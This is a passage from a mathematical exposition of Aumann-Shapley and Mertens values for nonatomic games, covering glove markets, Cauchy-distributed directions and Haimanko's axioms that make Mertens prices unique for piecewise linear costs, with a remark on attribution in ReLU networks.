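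where each $\mu_j$ is a nonatomic measure with $\mu_j(I)=1$, and $f$ is a function on $[0,1]^k$ with $f(0)=0$.

A cost problem becomes such a game if we scale each good so that its demand is 1 and divide the players into $k$ types. The players of type $j$ are the infinitesimal units of good $j$, and $\mu_j(S)$ is the fraction of those units that $S$ contains. The worth $v(S)$ is the cost of producing only the units in $S$. The measures are mutually singular, meaning that they are concentrated on disjoint sets of players, because each type has its own measure. The general theory also allows measures that overlap, as when one player owns some of several goods.

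A value is a rule $\varphi$ that divides the worth $v(I)$ among the players, so that $\varphi v(S)$ is the total amount that goes to the members of $S$. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, follows Aumann and Shapley in requiring four properties:

- Linearity, as for attribution methods.
- Efficiency: $\varphi v(I)=v(I)$, which is completeness under another name.
- Positivity: if the worth never falls when a coalition grows, no coalition receives a negative amount.
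- Symmetry: relabelling the players relabels their payoffs in the same way. Any one-to-one map of $I$ onto itself counts as a relabelling if it and its inverse are measurable.

Symmetry does a lot of work even without derivatives. Suppose $v=f(\mu_1)$ depends on one measure. Relabellings that preserve $\mu_1$ leave the game unchanged, so they must leave the payoffs unchanged too. Only multiples of $\mu_1$ have that property, and efficiency gives $\varphi v=f(1)\,\mu_1$, however irregular $f$ is between 0 and 1. With $k$ mutually singular measures, the same argument within each type gives

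$$\varphi v=a_1\mu_1+\dots+a_k\mu_k,\qquad a_1+\dots+a_k=f(1,\dots,1).$$

The number $a_j$ is the share of good $j$. Symmetry within types doesn't determine it, and that is the remaining problem.

### The diagonal formula

In a game with finitely many players, suppose the players arrive in random order. The Shapley value assigns each player the average amount by which their arrival raises the worth of the group already present. One way to generate the order is to draw an arrival time for each player, independently and uniformly from $[0,1]$.

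A player who arrives at time $t$ finds each of the others already present with probability $t$. If $n$ equal players make up type $j$, the fraction of them present has mean $t$ and variance $t(1-t)/n$. With 10,000 players, the standard deviation halfway through is half a percentage point. The coalition already present is therefore a nearly perfect sample of the population, with about the fraction $t$ of every type. If $f$ is continuously differentiable, a player who adds a small amount $w_j$ to coordinate $j$ raises the worth by about $w_j\,\partial_jf(t,\dots,t)$. Averaging over the arrival time gives Aumann and Shapley's diagonal formula,

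$$\varphi v(S)=\sum_{j=1}^k\mu_j(S)\int_0^1\partial_jf(t,\dots,t)\,dt .$$

Aumann and Shapley proved that the diagonal formula gives the only value on the space of games generated by smooth functions of nonatomic measures. When each good has its own type of player, the integrals in the formula are the Aumann-Shapley prices.

If $f$ has a kink on the diagonal, a nearly perfect sample is no longer enough, because the slopes on the two sides differ and the sample's small deviation from the diagonal determines which slope applies.

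### Two kinds of glove

The standard example is a market for gloves. Some players own left gloves and others own right gloves, with the same total of each. A pair sells for 1 and a single glove is worthless, so the worth of a coalition is the number of pairs it can form:

$$v(S)=\min\bigl(\mu_1(S),\mu_2(S)\bigr).$$

An arriving player with a left glove raises the worth only if left gloves are scarcer than right gloves among the players already present. In a perfect sample neither kind is scarcer, so the worth function has a kink at every point on the diagonal and the diagonal formula doesn't apply.

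Symmetry still gives an answer. A relabelling can exchange $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and this leaves the game unchanged, so any value that covers the game must be $\tfrac12(\mu_1+\mu_2)$. The same reasoning applies to functions that are not symmetric at all. Let

$$f(x)=\max(p\cdot x,\;q\cdot x),$$

where the coefficients $p_j$ and $q_j$ have the same total, so that the two pieces agree on the diagonal. Write $f(x)=q\cdot x+\max((p-q)\cdot x,\,0)$. The coefficients of $p-q$ add up to zero. Let $c$ be the sum of the positive ones, which is also the size of the sum of the negative ones. Let $\nu_1$ be the combination of the $\mu_j$ with the positive coefficients, divided by $c$, and let $\nu_2$ be the corresponding combination for the negative coefficients with their signs reversed. Then

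$$v=\sum_jq_j\mu_j+c\max(\nu_1-\nu_2,\,0)=\sum_jq_j\mu_j+c\,\nu_1-c\min(\nu_1,\nu_2).$$

If the goods have separate types, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are nonatomic measures of total 1 on disjoint sets of players. The last term is therefore a glove market, and a relabelling can exchange $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ although it may not be able to exchange any two of the original goods without changing the game. Its value is $\tfrac12(\nu_1+\nu_2)$, and linearity gives

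$$\varphi v=\sum_j\tfrac12(p_j+q_j)\,\mu_j .$$

Each good receives the average of its slopes on the two sides. If the slopes are $p=(4,0,1)$ on one side and $q=(1,2,2)$ on the other, the shares are $(2.5,\,1,\,1.5)$. The four axioms for path methods would allow any point between $p$ and $q$.

This argument assumes that a value exists on some space containing these games, and it covers only kinks where two pieces meet. When three or more pieces meet on the diagonal, as with three kinds of glove, exchanging players doesn't always determine the shares so directly.

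### Limits of finite games

One way to construct a value is to partition the players into finitely many groups, compute the Shapley value of the finite game in which each group is one player, and repeatedly refine the partition. If the Shapley values converge to the same limit for every sequence of refinements that eventually distinguishes all coalitions, that limit is the *asymptotic value*. *Asymptotic Values of Vector Measure Games* (Neyman and Smorodinsky, 2004) credits Kannai with introducing it in 1966. Neyman writes that Kannai, and Aumann and Shapley in their 1974 book, established that it exists for smooth games, where it agrees with the diagonal formula.

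For two kinds of glove, let $n_1$ players hold the left gloves and $n_2$ players the right gloves, in equal portions within each kind. Among the players present at time $t$, the fraction of left gloves minus the fraction of right gloves is approximately normal, with mean 0 and variance

$$t(1-t)\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right).$$

The normal distribution is symmetric about 0, so left gloves are scarcer about half of the time whatever $n_1$ and $n_2$ are. Each kind therefore receives half in the limit.

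With three kinds of glove, a set needs one of each, so $v=\min(\mu_1,\mu_2,\mu_3)$. The share of a kind is again the probability that it is the scarcest, but now this probability depends on how many people own it. Suppose $n$ players own each of the first two kinds and $m$ players own the third. The three deviations from the diagonal are roughly independent normal variables with variances proportional to $1/n$, $1/n$ and $1/m$. By the standard formula for two correlated normal variables, the third kind is the scarcest with probability

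$$\frac14+\frac1{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

| Owners of the third kind, compared with each other kind | Share of the third kind | Share of each other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer | close to 1/2 | close to 1/4 |
| Half as many | 0.366 | 0.317 |
| Equally many | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Twice as many | 0.304 | 0.348 |
| Far more | close to 1/4 | close to 3/8 |

The dependence remains as the partition is refined, because $m/n$ can stay the same while both numbers grow. Different sequences of partitions therefore give different limits, so the three-glove market has no asymptotic value. Neyman reports that Aumann and Shapley had already shown that the minimum of any three linearly independent nonatomic measures of total 1 has no asymptotic value.

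A 1977 theorem by Sergiu Hart explains the difference between markets with two kinds of glove and those with three. The *core* is the set of divisions of $v(I)$ that give every coalition at least its own worth. In non-negative market-type games, a coalition's worth scales in proportion to the coalition, and disjoint coalitions never lose by merging. Any asymptotic value of such a game must be a centre of symmetry of the core. Conversely, a centre of symmetry is the asymptotic value if each coalition's worth equals the least it receives in any core division, as in the glove markets. With two kinds of glove, the core is the segment between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and the value is its midpoint, but with three kinds the core is a triangle, which has no centre of symmetry, so there is no asymptotic value.

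In 1980 Hart obtained a limit for such games by fixing a population measure and allowing only partitions into groups of nearly equal population. For a market game whose core has finite dimension, the limit is an average of the core's corners, weighted according to a normal distribution whose covariance comes from the densities of the measures relative to the population. In the example above, the population measure fixes the ratio $m/n$ and so selects a row of the table. But the game itself does not include a population measure, so this rule can assign different shares in two economies where every coalition has the same worth. The rule therefore violates symmetry under all relabellings.

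According to Mertens (1988), in *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case*, no one before this work knew of a value on any space containing all markets with $n$ kinds of glove. Tauman had found one only for a fixed $n$ and mutually singular measures.

### Mertens's first derivative

Mertens constructed a value directly, without taking limits of finite games. He first replaced $v$ by the game

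$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(I\setminus S)+v(I)\bigr].$$

This change does not alter the Shapley value of a finite game, because reversing the order of arrival swaps the players who come before a given player with those who come after.

Next he extended the game to fractional coalitions, which are functions $\chi$ that specify what fraction of each player joins. A perfect sample of size $t$ is therefore the constant function $t$. If $v=f(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k)$, the extended worth of $\chi$ is $f(y)$, where $y_j=\int\chi\,d\mu_j$.

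The third step is a derivative taken in an unusual order. Let $\mathbf 1=(1,\dots,1)$. For a direction $y$, which may have coordinates of either sign, Mertens defined

$$w(y)=\lim_{\tau\downarrow0}\frac1{2\tau}\int_0^1\bigl[f(t\mathbf 1+\tau y)-f(t\mathbf 1-\tau y)\bigr]dt .$$

(Near the ends of the diagonal, where $\chi$ could leave the allowed range, he replaced fractions below 0 by 0 and fractions above 1 by 1.) The integral comes before the limit, so $f$ need not have a derivative at any particular point. If $f$ is $C^1$, the result is

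$$w(y)=\sum_jy_j\int_0^1\partial_jf(t\mathbf 1)\,dt .$$

This is linear in $y$, and its coefficients are the shares of the diagonal formula.

The two-glove market also becomes linear at this step. At the point $t\mathbf 1+\tau y$ the minimum is $t+\tau\min(y_1,y_2)$, and at $t\mathbf 1-\tau y$ it is $t-\tau\max(y_1,y_2)$. Their difference divided by $2\tau$ is

$$w(y)=\tfrac12\bigl[\min(y_1,y_2)+\max(y_1,y_2)\bigr]=\tfrac12(y_1+y_2).$$

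Both coefficients are $1/2$, and no assumption about how samples scatter was necessary.

With three kinds of glove, $w(y)$ is half the sum of the smallest and largest coordinates, which is not linear. It equals $1/2$ at each of $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, so using these values as shares would give a total of $3/2$ instead of 1. Turning $w$ into a division therefore takes another step.

### Averaging over directions

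Mertens differentiated once more, this time away from the diagonal. He chose a random direction $z$, measured how $w$ changes at $z$ when a coalition $S$ joins, and averaged:

$$\varphi v(S)=\mathbb E\left[\lim_{\delta\to0}\frac{w(z+\delta\mu(S))-w(z)}{\delta}\right],\qquad \mu(S)=(\mu_1(S),\dots,\mu_k(S)).$$

For three kinds of glove, if the coordinates of $z$ are all different, $w$ has slope $1/2$ in the smallest and largest coordinates and slope 0 in the middle one. If the distribution of $z$ is symmetric in the three coordinates, each average slope is $1/3$, and the shares add up to 1.

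Efficiency holds for any law of $z$. The function $w$ satisfies

$$w(a\mathbf 1+by)=a\,f(\mathbf 1)+b\,w(y)$$

for all numbers $a$ and $b$, so it is linear on every plane that contains the diagonal. If $S$ is the whole population, then $\mu(S)=\mathbf 1$ and the quotient is exactly $f(\mathbf 1)$.

The payoffs must also be additive, meaning that two disjoint coalitions together receive the sum of what they receive separately. This holds if $z$ has a probability density. Adding one coalition $S$ first replaces $z$ by $z+\delta\mu(S)$, whose distribution becomes indistinguishable from that of $z$ as $\delta$ shrinks. In the limit, the second coalition therefore contributes the same on average as if it had joined alone.

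### Why the law is Cauchy

The normal law looks like the obvious choice for $z$, since large samples do scatter normally around the diagonal. A game with four types shows why it fails. Let

$$v=\min\bigl(\mu_1,\;\mu_2,\;\tfrac12(\mu_3+\mu_4)\bigr).$$

The measure $\nu=\tfrac12(\mu_3+\mu_4)$ is nonatomic, has total 1, and is concentrated on different players from $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Relabelling the players can therefore exchange $\nu$ with $\mu_1$ or $\mu_2$, so a value must give $\nu$ the share $1/3$. But if the coordinates of $z$ are independent standard normal variables, the coordinate for $\nu$ is $\tfrac12(z_3+z_4)$, which has variance $1/2$ instead of 1. This coordinate is the smallest of the three with probability 0.304, and the largest with the same probability, so $\nu$ receives 0.304 instead of $1/3$. A third kind of glove with twice as many owners also receives 0.304.

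The game has no record of whether $\nu$ consists of one type or two, so the law has to give the same result in both cases. Mertens showed that this requirement leaves only one law of directions:

1. Take an infinite sequence of nonatomic measures $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ of total 1 on disjoint sets of players. Relabelling can permute them, so the joint law of $z_1,z_2,\dots$ must be the same in every order.
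2. By de Finetti's theorem, one can generate such a sequence by first choosing a probability law $F$, possibly at random, and then drawing every $z_j$ independently from $F$.
3. The average $\tfrac1n(\mu_1+\dots+\mu_n)$ is again a nonatomic measure of total 1. It is concentrated on different players from the remaining measures. The mean of $n$ independent draws from $F$ must therefore also have the law $F$, for every $n$.
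4. Only the Cauchy laws have this property. They are the laws of $m+\sigma U$, where $\sigma\ge0$ and $U$ has the density $1/(\pi(1+u^2))$.

One direction of the last claim follows from a short calculation with characteristic functions. A standard Cauchy variable $U$ has $\mathbb E\,e^{isU}=e^{-|s|}$, and the mean of $n$ independent copies has characteristic function $(e^{-|s|/n})^n$, which is again $e^{-|s|}$. For a standard normal variable, averaging changes the characteristic function from $e^{-s^2/2}$ to $e^{-s^2/(2n)}$, which means less scatter.

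The constants $m$ and $\sigma$ do not affect the value as long as $\sigma>0$. Changing $m$ moves $z$ parallel to the diagonal, and changing $\sigma$ stretches it, and neither changes the slopes of $w$. So we can take $m=0$ and $\sigma=1$. If the types are disjoint, the coordinates of $z$ are then independent standard Cauchy variables. If the measures overlap, the coordinates are dependent, with

$$\mathbb E\,e^{i s\cdot z}=\exp\left(-\int_I\Bigl|\sum_js_j\frac{d\mu_j}{d\nu}\Bigr|\,d\nu\right),$$

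where $\nu$ is now any measure relative to which all the $\mu_j$ have densities, for example their sum.

The Cauchy law doesn't describe how samples scatter in a large finite game. For three kinds of glove, the Mertens value of $1/3$ each agrees with the limit of finite games if all kinds have equally many owners, but not if one kind has twice as many. The Mertens value is for a different problem, dividing the worth when only the worths of coalitions are known.

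### A derivative that selects a side

For games with disjoint types, an equivalent formula avoids the function $w$. It uses the directional derivative

$$df(x;y)=\lim_{\varepsilon\downarrow0}\frac{f(x+\varepsilon y)-f(x)}{\varepsilon},$$

and then differentiates the result with respect to the direction $y$:

$$df(x;y;z)=\lim_{\varepsilon\downarrow0}\frac{df(x;y+\varepsilon z)-df(x;y)}{\varepsilon}.$$

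This *second directional derivative* is the rate of change in direction $z$ after an infinitesimal step from $x$ in direction $y$. If $f$ has a gradient at $x$, then $df(x;y)=\nabla f(x)\cdot y$ and $df(x;y;z)=\nabla f(x)\cdot z$, so the step makes no difference. At a kink, the derivative uses the slope on the side the step moves to. It exists for all convex, concave and piecewise linear functions at interior points of the box.

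With $X=(X_1,\dots,X_k)$ a vector of independent standard Cauchy variables, the Mertens value is

$$\varphi v(S)=\mathbb E\int_0^1df\bigl(t\mathbf 1;\,X;\,\mu(S)\bigr)\,dt .$$

The two-sided difference in $w$ is no longer needed because $-X$ has the same distribution as $X$, so each side of the diagonal still has the right weight.

In the two-glove market, $df(t\mathbf 1;y)=\min(y_1,y_2)$ at every interior point of the diagonal. Its slope in $y_1$ is 1 if $y_1<y_2$ and 0 if $y_1>y_2$, and a tie $X_1=X_2$ has probability zero. The share of the left gloves is therefore

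$$a_1=\int_0^1P(X_1<X_2)\,dt=\tfrac12 .$$

The formula also handles the median of three numbers, for which the straight-line formula gave every coordinate a share of zero. After a step in direction $X$, raising a coordinate raises the median exactly when that coordinate is the middle one. Each coordinate is the middle one with probability $1/3$, so each share is $1/3$ and efficiency holds.

For a general piecewise linear game, the value is the average of the gradients of the pieces that meet at the diagonal, each weighted by the probability that the Cauchy step lands on that piece. Mertens expressed these probabilities explicitly as a sum of integrals, which he described as "not very transparent". When only two pieces meet, a step lands on the first piece exactly when the opposite step lands on the second, so each weight is $1/2$, in agreement with the argument from gloves.

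### Which games have a Mertens value

The construction covers all smooth functions of finitely many nonatomic measures, and all games built from finitely many measures by sums, products, maxima and minima. It also covers every market game that depends on finitely many measures, including glove markets with any number of glove types. Neyman adds all continuous concave functions of finitely many nonatomic measures. The domain also includes many games with jumps, such as majority games, which raise separate problems.

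The Mertens value is symmetric under every relabelling of the players, and it has norm 1. The norm here is the variation of a game, the largest possible total of absolute changes

$$\sum_i|v(S_{i+1})-v(S_i)|$$

along an increasing chain of coalitions $S_1\subset S_2\subset\cdots$. Norm 1 means that the value never has a larger variation than the game. Two games whose difference has small variation therefore have nearly equal values. Small differences in worth are not enough. The earlier example $\tfrac1n\sin(n(x_1-x_2))$ has variation 2 for every $n$, however small its values are, because a chain can add the two types in tiny alternating steps near the diagonal. Its shares of 1 and $-1$ also have variation 2, so they reach the bound.

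Neyman proved in 1977 that any value continuous in this norm depends only on coalitions near the diagonal, meaning those that are nearly perfect samples of the population. If two games agree on all coalitions for which $\mu_1(S),\dots,\mu_k(S)$ are within some fixed $\varepsilon$ of one another, their values are equal.

A Lipschitz function can still fall outside the domain. Neyman gives the example

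$$f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)\,\sin\log|x_1-x_2| ,$$

with $f=0$ on the diagonal. If $d=y_1-y_2$, the quotient in the definition of $w$ equals $d\sin\log(\tau|d|)$, apart from a vanishing contribution at the ends. As $\tau$ goes to zero this oscillates forever. The function looks the same at every scale except for a shift in the phase of the sine, so no infinitesimal step can select a slope.

Neyman also constructed a value of norm 1 for a larger space, which contains all games of bounded variation $f(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k)$ with $f$ continuous at the two ends of the diagonal. For a small $\delta>0$, he averaged marginal contributions at points displaced from the diagonal by $\delta^2$ times a random Cauchy direction, then let $\delta$ go to zero. Where the averages oscillate, he used a generalised limit, which is a linear, monotonic rule that assigns a number to every bounded function of $\delta$.

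This establishes existence but leaves the answer open for the oscillating example. With disjoint types, the average for the first type approaches

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\sin\log(\delta^2|D|)+\cos\log(\delta^2|D|)\bigr],\qquad D=X_1-X_2 .$$

A calculation with the Cauchy density shows that this oscillates between about $-0.56$ and $0.56$ as $\delta$ shrinks. The second type always receives the opposite amount, since $f(\mathbf 1)=0$. Different generalised limits therefore give different shares. Each share comes from a value that satisfies all four properties and has norm 1, so the value is not unique on this larger space.

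### Where the value is unique

Mertens's theorem about the Cauchy law covers only rules that average derivatives over random directions. It shows that only one law of directions makes such a rule symmetric. The theorem does not rule out values that arise in other ways, so it does not prove that the value is unique. Mertens called the result a weak form of uniqueness.

Uniqueness of the value must be proved separately for each space of games, because it does not automatically carry over from one space to another. A larger space contains more games whose payoffs need determining. On a smaller space, fewer equations connect the payoffs of different games, and Neyman cites an example by Hart and himself of a subspace of the smooth games with more than one value.

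For functions with kinks, Haimanko supplied the first such proofs. He showed that the Mertens value is the only value on finite-type market games, the market games in which finitely many disjoint types make up the population. In 2001 Haimanko described uniqueness as unknown beyond these games. Neyman's survey of the same year attributes to him uniqueness on two classes, both with disjoint types:

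- the games that are continuous piecewise linear functions of finitely many nonatomic measures;
- the linear combinations of games in which $f$ is concave and Lipschitz and its marginal returns do not rise as all coordinates grow in proportion.

The second class contains the finite-type market games with Lipschitz $f$, because doubling every input in a market doubles the output and leaves marginal returns unchanged. Neither class contains the oscillating example, because its slopes do not converge at the diagonal.

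The restriction to disjoint types causes no problem in cost sharing, because the units of different goods are always different players. But the known uniqueness result for games covered only finite-type markets, so Haimanko had to prove uniqueness for prices directly, drawing partly on his earlier proof for games.

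## The unique rule for piecewise linear costs

Haimanko proved in 2001 that five axioms uniquely determine the prices for every piecewise linear cost function, even one with kinks along the diagonal. The axioms are essentially those of the 1982 theorem for smooth costs, and the resulting prices are the Mertens value expressed as a price for each good. Networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling compute piecewise linear functions, so if one accepts the axioms, there is only one way to divide a network's output at a tie.

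### The five axioms

A price mechanism $\psi$ takes a cost function $f$ with $f(0)=0$ and a vector $a$ of positive demands. It assigns a price $\psi_j(f,a)$ to each unit of good $j$, so the good's share of the cost is $a_j\psi_j(f,a)$. Below, $*$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

- Cost sharing: the prices cover the cost exactly, $a\cdot\psi(f,a)=f(a)$.
- Additivity: $\psi(f+g,a)=\psi(f,a)+\psi(g,a)$.
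- Monotonicity: if $f-g$ never falls as quantities increase, then $\psi_i(f,a)\ge\psi_i(g,a)$ for every good $i$.
- Rescaling invariance: a change of units converts the prices and leaves the shares alone. If $g(x)=f(\alpha*x)$ for a vector $\alpha$ of positive numbers, then $\psi(g,\alpha^{-1}*a)=\alpha*\psi(f,a)$, where $\alpha^{-1}$ has the coordinates $1/\alpha_j$.
- Consistency: sort $m$ goods into groups $S_1,\dots,S_k$, and let $\pi(x)$ list the total quantity in each group. If the cost depends only on these totals, each good has the unit price of its merged group: $\psi_j(f\circ\pi,b)=\psi_i(f,\pi(b))$ for every $j$ in $S_i$.

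For example, suppose a dairy sells the same milk in red and blue cartons, and its costs depend on the total amount of milk and on the amount of cheese. Consistency requires the milk to have the same price per litre in both cartons, equal to the price if all the milk came in red cartons. It also requires the price of cheese to be the same whether the dairy uses one colour of carton or two, because cheese is a group of its own.

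Positivity is the special case of monotonicity with $g=0$. Given additivity, the two conditions are equivalent for piecewise linear costs, because $f-g$ is also a piecewise linear cost. Monotonicity is stronger for convex costs, because the difference of two convex functions may not be convex.

Haimanko did not have to assume symmetry or dummy, because both follow from the axioms. Symmetry means that listing the goods in a different order does not change their prices. It is the special case of consistency in which each group contains one good.

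Deriving Dummy also requires rescaling invariance. Suppose $f$ does not depend on good $j$, which has price $p$. Replace $x_j$ in the formula for $f$ by $\tfrac13x_j+\tfrac23x_{k+1}$, where good $k+1$ is new and has the same demand as good $j$. The resulting function depends on neither good, so exchanging them leaves it unchanged, and by symmetry they have equal prices. The amounts $u=\tfrac13x_j$ and $v=\tfrac23x_{k+1}$ enter only through their sum, so by consistency a unit of $u$ and a unit of $v$ each cost $p$. Rescaling then gives good $j$ the price $\tfrac13p$ and the new good the price $\tfrac23p$. Since the two prices are equal, $p=0$.

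### Two classes and one mechanism

The theorem covers two classes of cost functions, both with $f(0)=0$. The first consists of the convex Lipschitz functions whose marginal costs do not fall as all quantities grow in proportion. The second consists of the continuous, non-decreasing, piecewise linear functions.

Neither class contains the other. The cost $x_1^2$ belongs only to the first. The cost $\max(x_1,\,2x_2-\tfrac12)$ is convex, but it belongs only to the second because the marginal cost of good 1 falls from 1 to 0 at the midpoint of the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

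On both classes, Haimanko defined the Mertens mechanism

$$\varphi_j(f,a)=\mathbb E\int_0^1 df\bigl(ta;\,a*X;\,e_j\bigr)\,dt ,$$

where $X_1,\dots,X_k$ are independent standard Cauchy variables and $e_j$ is the $j$th unit vector. This is the formula for games with disjoint types, with the random step scaled by the demands. It gives the Aumann-Shapley prices whenever the path only crosses kinks.

For a piecewise linear cost, additivity, monotonicity and rescaling invariance hold because the random step lands inside one linear piece with probability one, and the formula then uses that piece's gradient. Cost sharing holds because, at almost every point on the path, all the pieces that meet there grow at the same rate along the path.

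Consistency depends on the Cauchy distribution. Suppose the cost depends on goods 1 and 2 only through their sum, with demands $b_1$ and $b_2$. The step changes that sum by $b_1X_1+b_2X_2$. A weighted average of independent standard Cauchy variables is also standard Cauchy, so this change has the same distribution as $(b_1+b_2)U$, where $U$ is standard Cauchy. This is the step for a single good with demand $b_1+b_2$. The average slopes are therefore the same whether the goods are separate or merged.

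Haimanko proved the converse, that any mechanism satisfying the five axioms on either class must be the Mertens mechanism. He noted that the result also holds for convex costs with constant returns to scale, where doubling all quantities doubles the cost. This case needs a separate proof because these costs form only part of the first class.

For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with demands $(1,1)$, the slope in $x_1$ after the step is 1 if $X_1>X_2$ and 0 otherwise, so the shares are $(1/2,1/2)$. As in games, each good's charge is the average of its two marginal costs whenever two pieces meet along the path. The charge for producing water at the Danish waterworks Nordenskov Vandværk is therefore about 268,000 kroner, or 61 per cent of the total cost, which is the midpoint of the range that the path-method axioms allow.

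### Replacing the diagonal by directions

To prove the theorem, we use rescaling invariance to measure each good as a fraction of its demand. All demands are then 1, and the path is the diagonal from 0 to $\mathbf 1=(1,\dots,1)$.

Haimanko first extended the mechanism from non-decreasing costs to all piecewise linear functions that vanish at zero. Any such $f$ is the difference of two non-decreasing ones, for instance $f+c\,(x_1+\dots+x_k)$ and $c\,(x_1+\dots+x_k)$ with $c$ large. The prices for $f$ are the prices for the first function minus those for the second, and additivity ensures that they are the same for every choice of the two functions.

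In the classical proof, the gradient is a continuous function on the box, and each price is a positive linear functional of the gradient. To restore continuity at kinks, Haimanko replaced each point $t\mathbf 1$ of the diagonal with many points $(t,y)$, one for every unit vector $y$ perpendicular to the diagonal. A sequence that approaches $t\mathbf 1$ from direction $y$ now converges to $(t,y)$.

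With two goods there are only two such directions, so the new space is a square cut along its diagonal, with a copy of the diagonal in each half. The slope of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ in $x_1$ is 1 on one half and 0 on the other, so the slope is continuous on the cut square. With three goods the directions form a circle, and a tube replaces the diagonal.

At $(t,y)$, take $df(t\mathbf 1;y;e_j)$ as the partial derivative with respect to good $j$. If all the partial derivatives are non-negative, then $f$ is non-decreasing and its prices are non-negative. Each price is therefore a positive linear functional of the $k$ partial derivatives. A linear cost $c\cdot x$ has the price $c_j$ for good $j$, by dummy and cost sharing, so the contribution of any other good's partial derivative is zero when that derivative is constant. A positive functional that is zero on constants is zero on all bounded functions.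 The price of good $j$ thus depends only on the $j$th partial derivative, and by the Riesz representation theorem it is an average of that derivative,

$$\psi_j(f,\mathbf 1)=\int \partial_jf\;d\lambda_j ,$$

for some probability measure $\lambda_j$ on the new space. The formula holds for continuous derivatives and also for derivatives whose discontinuities have $\lambda_j$-measure zero, because continuous functions can bound them from above and below with nearly equal averages.

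It remains to find the measure, using costs whose prices are already known. Take a point $x$ off the diagonal. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a non-decreasing polynomial whose slope in $x_j$ exceeds $1/2$ near $x$ but is below $\varepsilon$ on the diagonal. By the classical theorem, the price of good $j$ is below $\varepsilon$. This price is also at least half the measure of the neighbourhood, so the neighbourhood has measure zero because $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary. All of $\lambda_j$ therefore lies on the diagonal.

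Piecewise linear costs do not include these polynomials, so Haimanko instead used the 1984 theorem of Samet and colleagues. He described the theorem as covering every piecewise linear cost that has a gradient at all but finitely many points of the diagonal. The theorem actually covers a narrower class, in which kinks must lie on hyperplanes with non-negative coefficients. This class is still sufficient, because functions in it can uniformly approximate the gradient of any polynomial.

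The measure is also uniform in time, meaning that the directions attached to times between 0 and $t$ have total measure $t$. This follows from considering costs that depend only on $x_1+\dots+x_k$, which consistency reduces to the case of a single good.

Finally, the measure gives opposite directions equal weight. For a cost with two pieces that meet on the diagonal, symmetry, consistency and rescaling give the average of the two slopes, as in the market for two kinds of glove, so half of the measure must lie on each side of the kink. This is true for almost every position of the kink, and a measure on a sphere that gives half its weight to almost every hemisphere is symmetric about the centre.

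With two goods, the proof would be complete here, since there are only two directions and each has weight $1/2$. With three or more goods, many probability distributions over directions are symmetric, and choosing among them requires consistency between costs with different numbers of goods.

### Why the directions are Cauchy

Take a cost $f$ of $k$ goods and split good $j$ by replacing $x_j$ with $(1-\alpha)x_j+\alpha x_{k+1}$. By consistency and rescaling, the price of the new good is $\alpha$ times the price of good $j$ in $f$. In terms of measures, averaging two of the coordinates with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ must turn the law of directions for $k+1$ goods into the law for $k$ goods. Letting $\alpha$ go to zero shows that dropping a coordinate must do the same (for $k\ge3$). With symmetry, this implies that the measure is the same for every $j$ and does not change when the coordinates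 are reordered.

Haimanko (2002), in *Payoffs in Nondifferentiable Perfectly Competitive TU Economies*, proved that only Cauchy directions have all these properties. He wrote the paper before the one on cost sharing, which uses this lemma. The argument resembles Mertens's, but the coordinates $x_1,x_2,\dots$ of a direction are determined only up to adding the same number to all of them and multiplying them all by the same positive number. Haimanko therefore used ratios that neither operation changes:

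$$z_i=\frac{x_i-x_4}{w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3},\qquad i\ge5,\qquad w_1+w_2+w_3=0 .$$

Dropping a coordinate gives the law for fewer goods, so the $z_i$ form an infinite sequence. Reordering the sequence does not change its law, so by de Finetti's theorem the $z_i$ are independent draws from one law, which may itself be random. Taking a weighted average of two coordinates also gives the law for fewer goods, so $\alpha z_5+(1-\alpha)z_6$ has the same law as $z_5$ for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

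A short calculation identifies this law. Let $\phi(s)=\mathbb E\,e^{isz}$ be its characteristic function. The averaging condition is $\phi(\alpha s)\,\phi((1-\alpha)s)=\phi(s)$, and with $u=\alpha s$ and $v=(1-\alpha)s$ it becomes

$$\phi(u)\,\phi(v)=\phi(u+v)\qquad\text{for all }u,v\ge0 .$$

The continuous solutions are exponentials. Since $|\phi|\le1$ and $\phi(-s)$ is the complex conjugate of $\phi(s)$, we get $\phi(s)=e^{ims-\sigma|s|}$ with $\sigma\ge0$, which is the characteristic function of $m+\sigma U$ for a standard Cauchy $U$.

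The case $\sigma=0$ is impossible because all the $z_i$ would then be equal, and dropping the first four coordinates would leave a step with no direction. For $\sigma>0$, both constants cancel in the ratios $(z_i-z_5)/(z_6-z_5)$. These ratios determine the direction up to sign, and opposite directions have equal weight. So the direction has the same distribution as the direction of a step with independent standard Cauchy coordinates.

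The measure is now the product of the uniform distribution on time and the Cauchy distribution on directions. For a piecewise linear $f$, the partial derivatives on the new space are continuous except at finitely many times and in directions on the boundary between two pieces. Both sets have measure zero, so the averaging formula applies to $f$, and it is the same formula that defines the Mertens mechanism.

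The lemma comes from Haimanko's uniqueness proof for finite-type market games. The proof assumes efficiency, invariance under relabelling and additivity across separate markets, and that payoffs in two games never differ by more than the games do. Edhan (2012) later removed the restriction to finitely many types in a paper with the same title as Haimanko's, *Payoffs in Nondifferentiable Perfectly Competitive TU Economies*.

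### Splitting a tied input

Consider the cost

$$f(x)=\max\Bigl(x_1,\;x_2,\;\frac{x_3+x_4}{2}\Bigr)$$

with all four demands equal to 1. The three terms tie along the whole path, and the total cost is 1.

We can derive the shares from consistency without using probability. If we measure goods 3 and 4 in units twice as large, then $u=x_3/2$ and $v=x_4/2$ each have demand $1/2$, and the cost is $\max(x_1,x_2,u+v)$. Merging $u$ and $v$ gives one good with demand 1, and by symmetry each of the three goods then has unit price $1/3$. By consistency, $u$ and $v$ each have this unit price when treated separately, so the share of each is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac16$. The shares are $(1/3,\,1/3,\,1/6,\,1/6)$.

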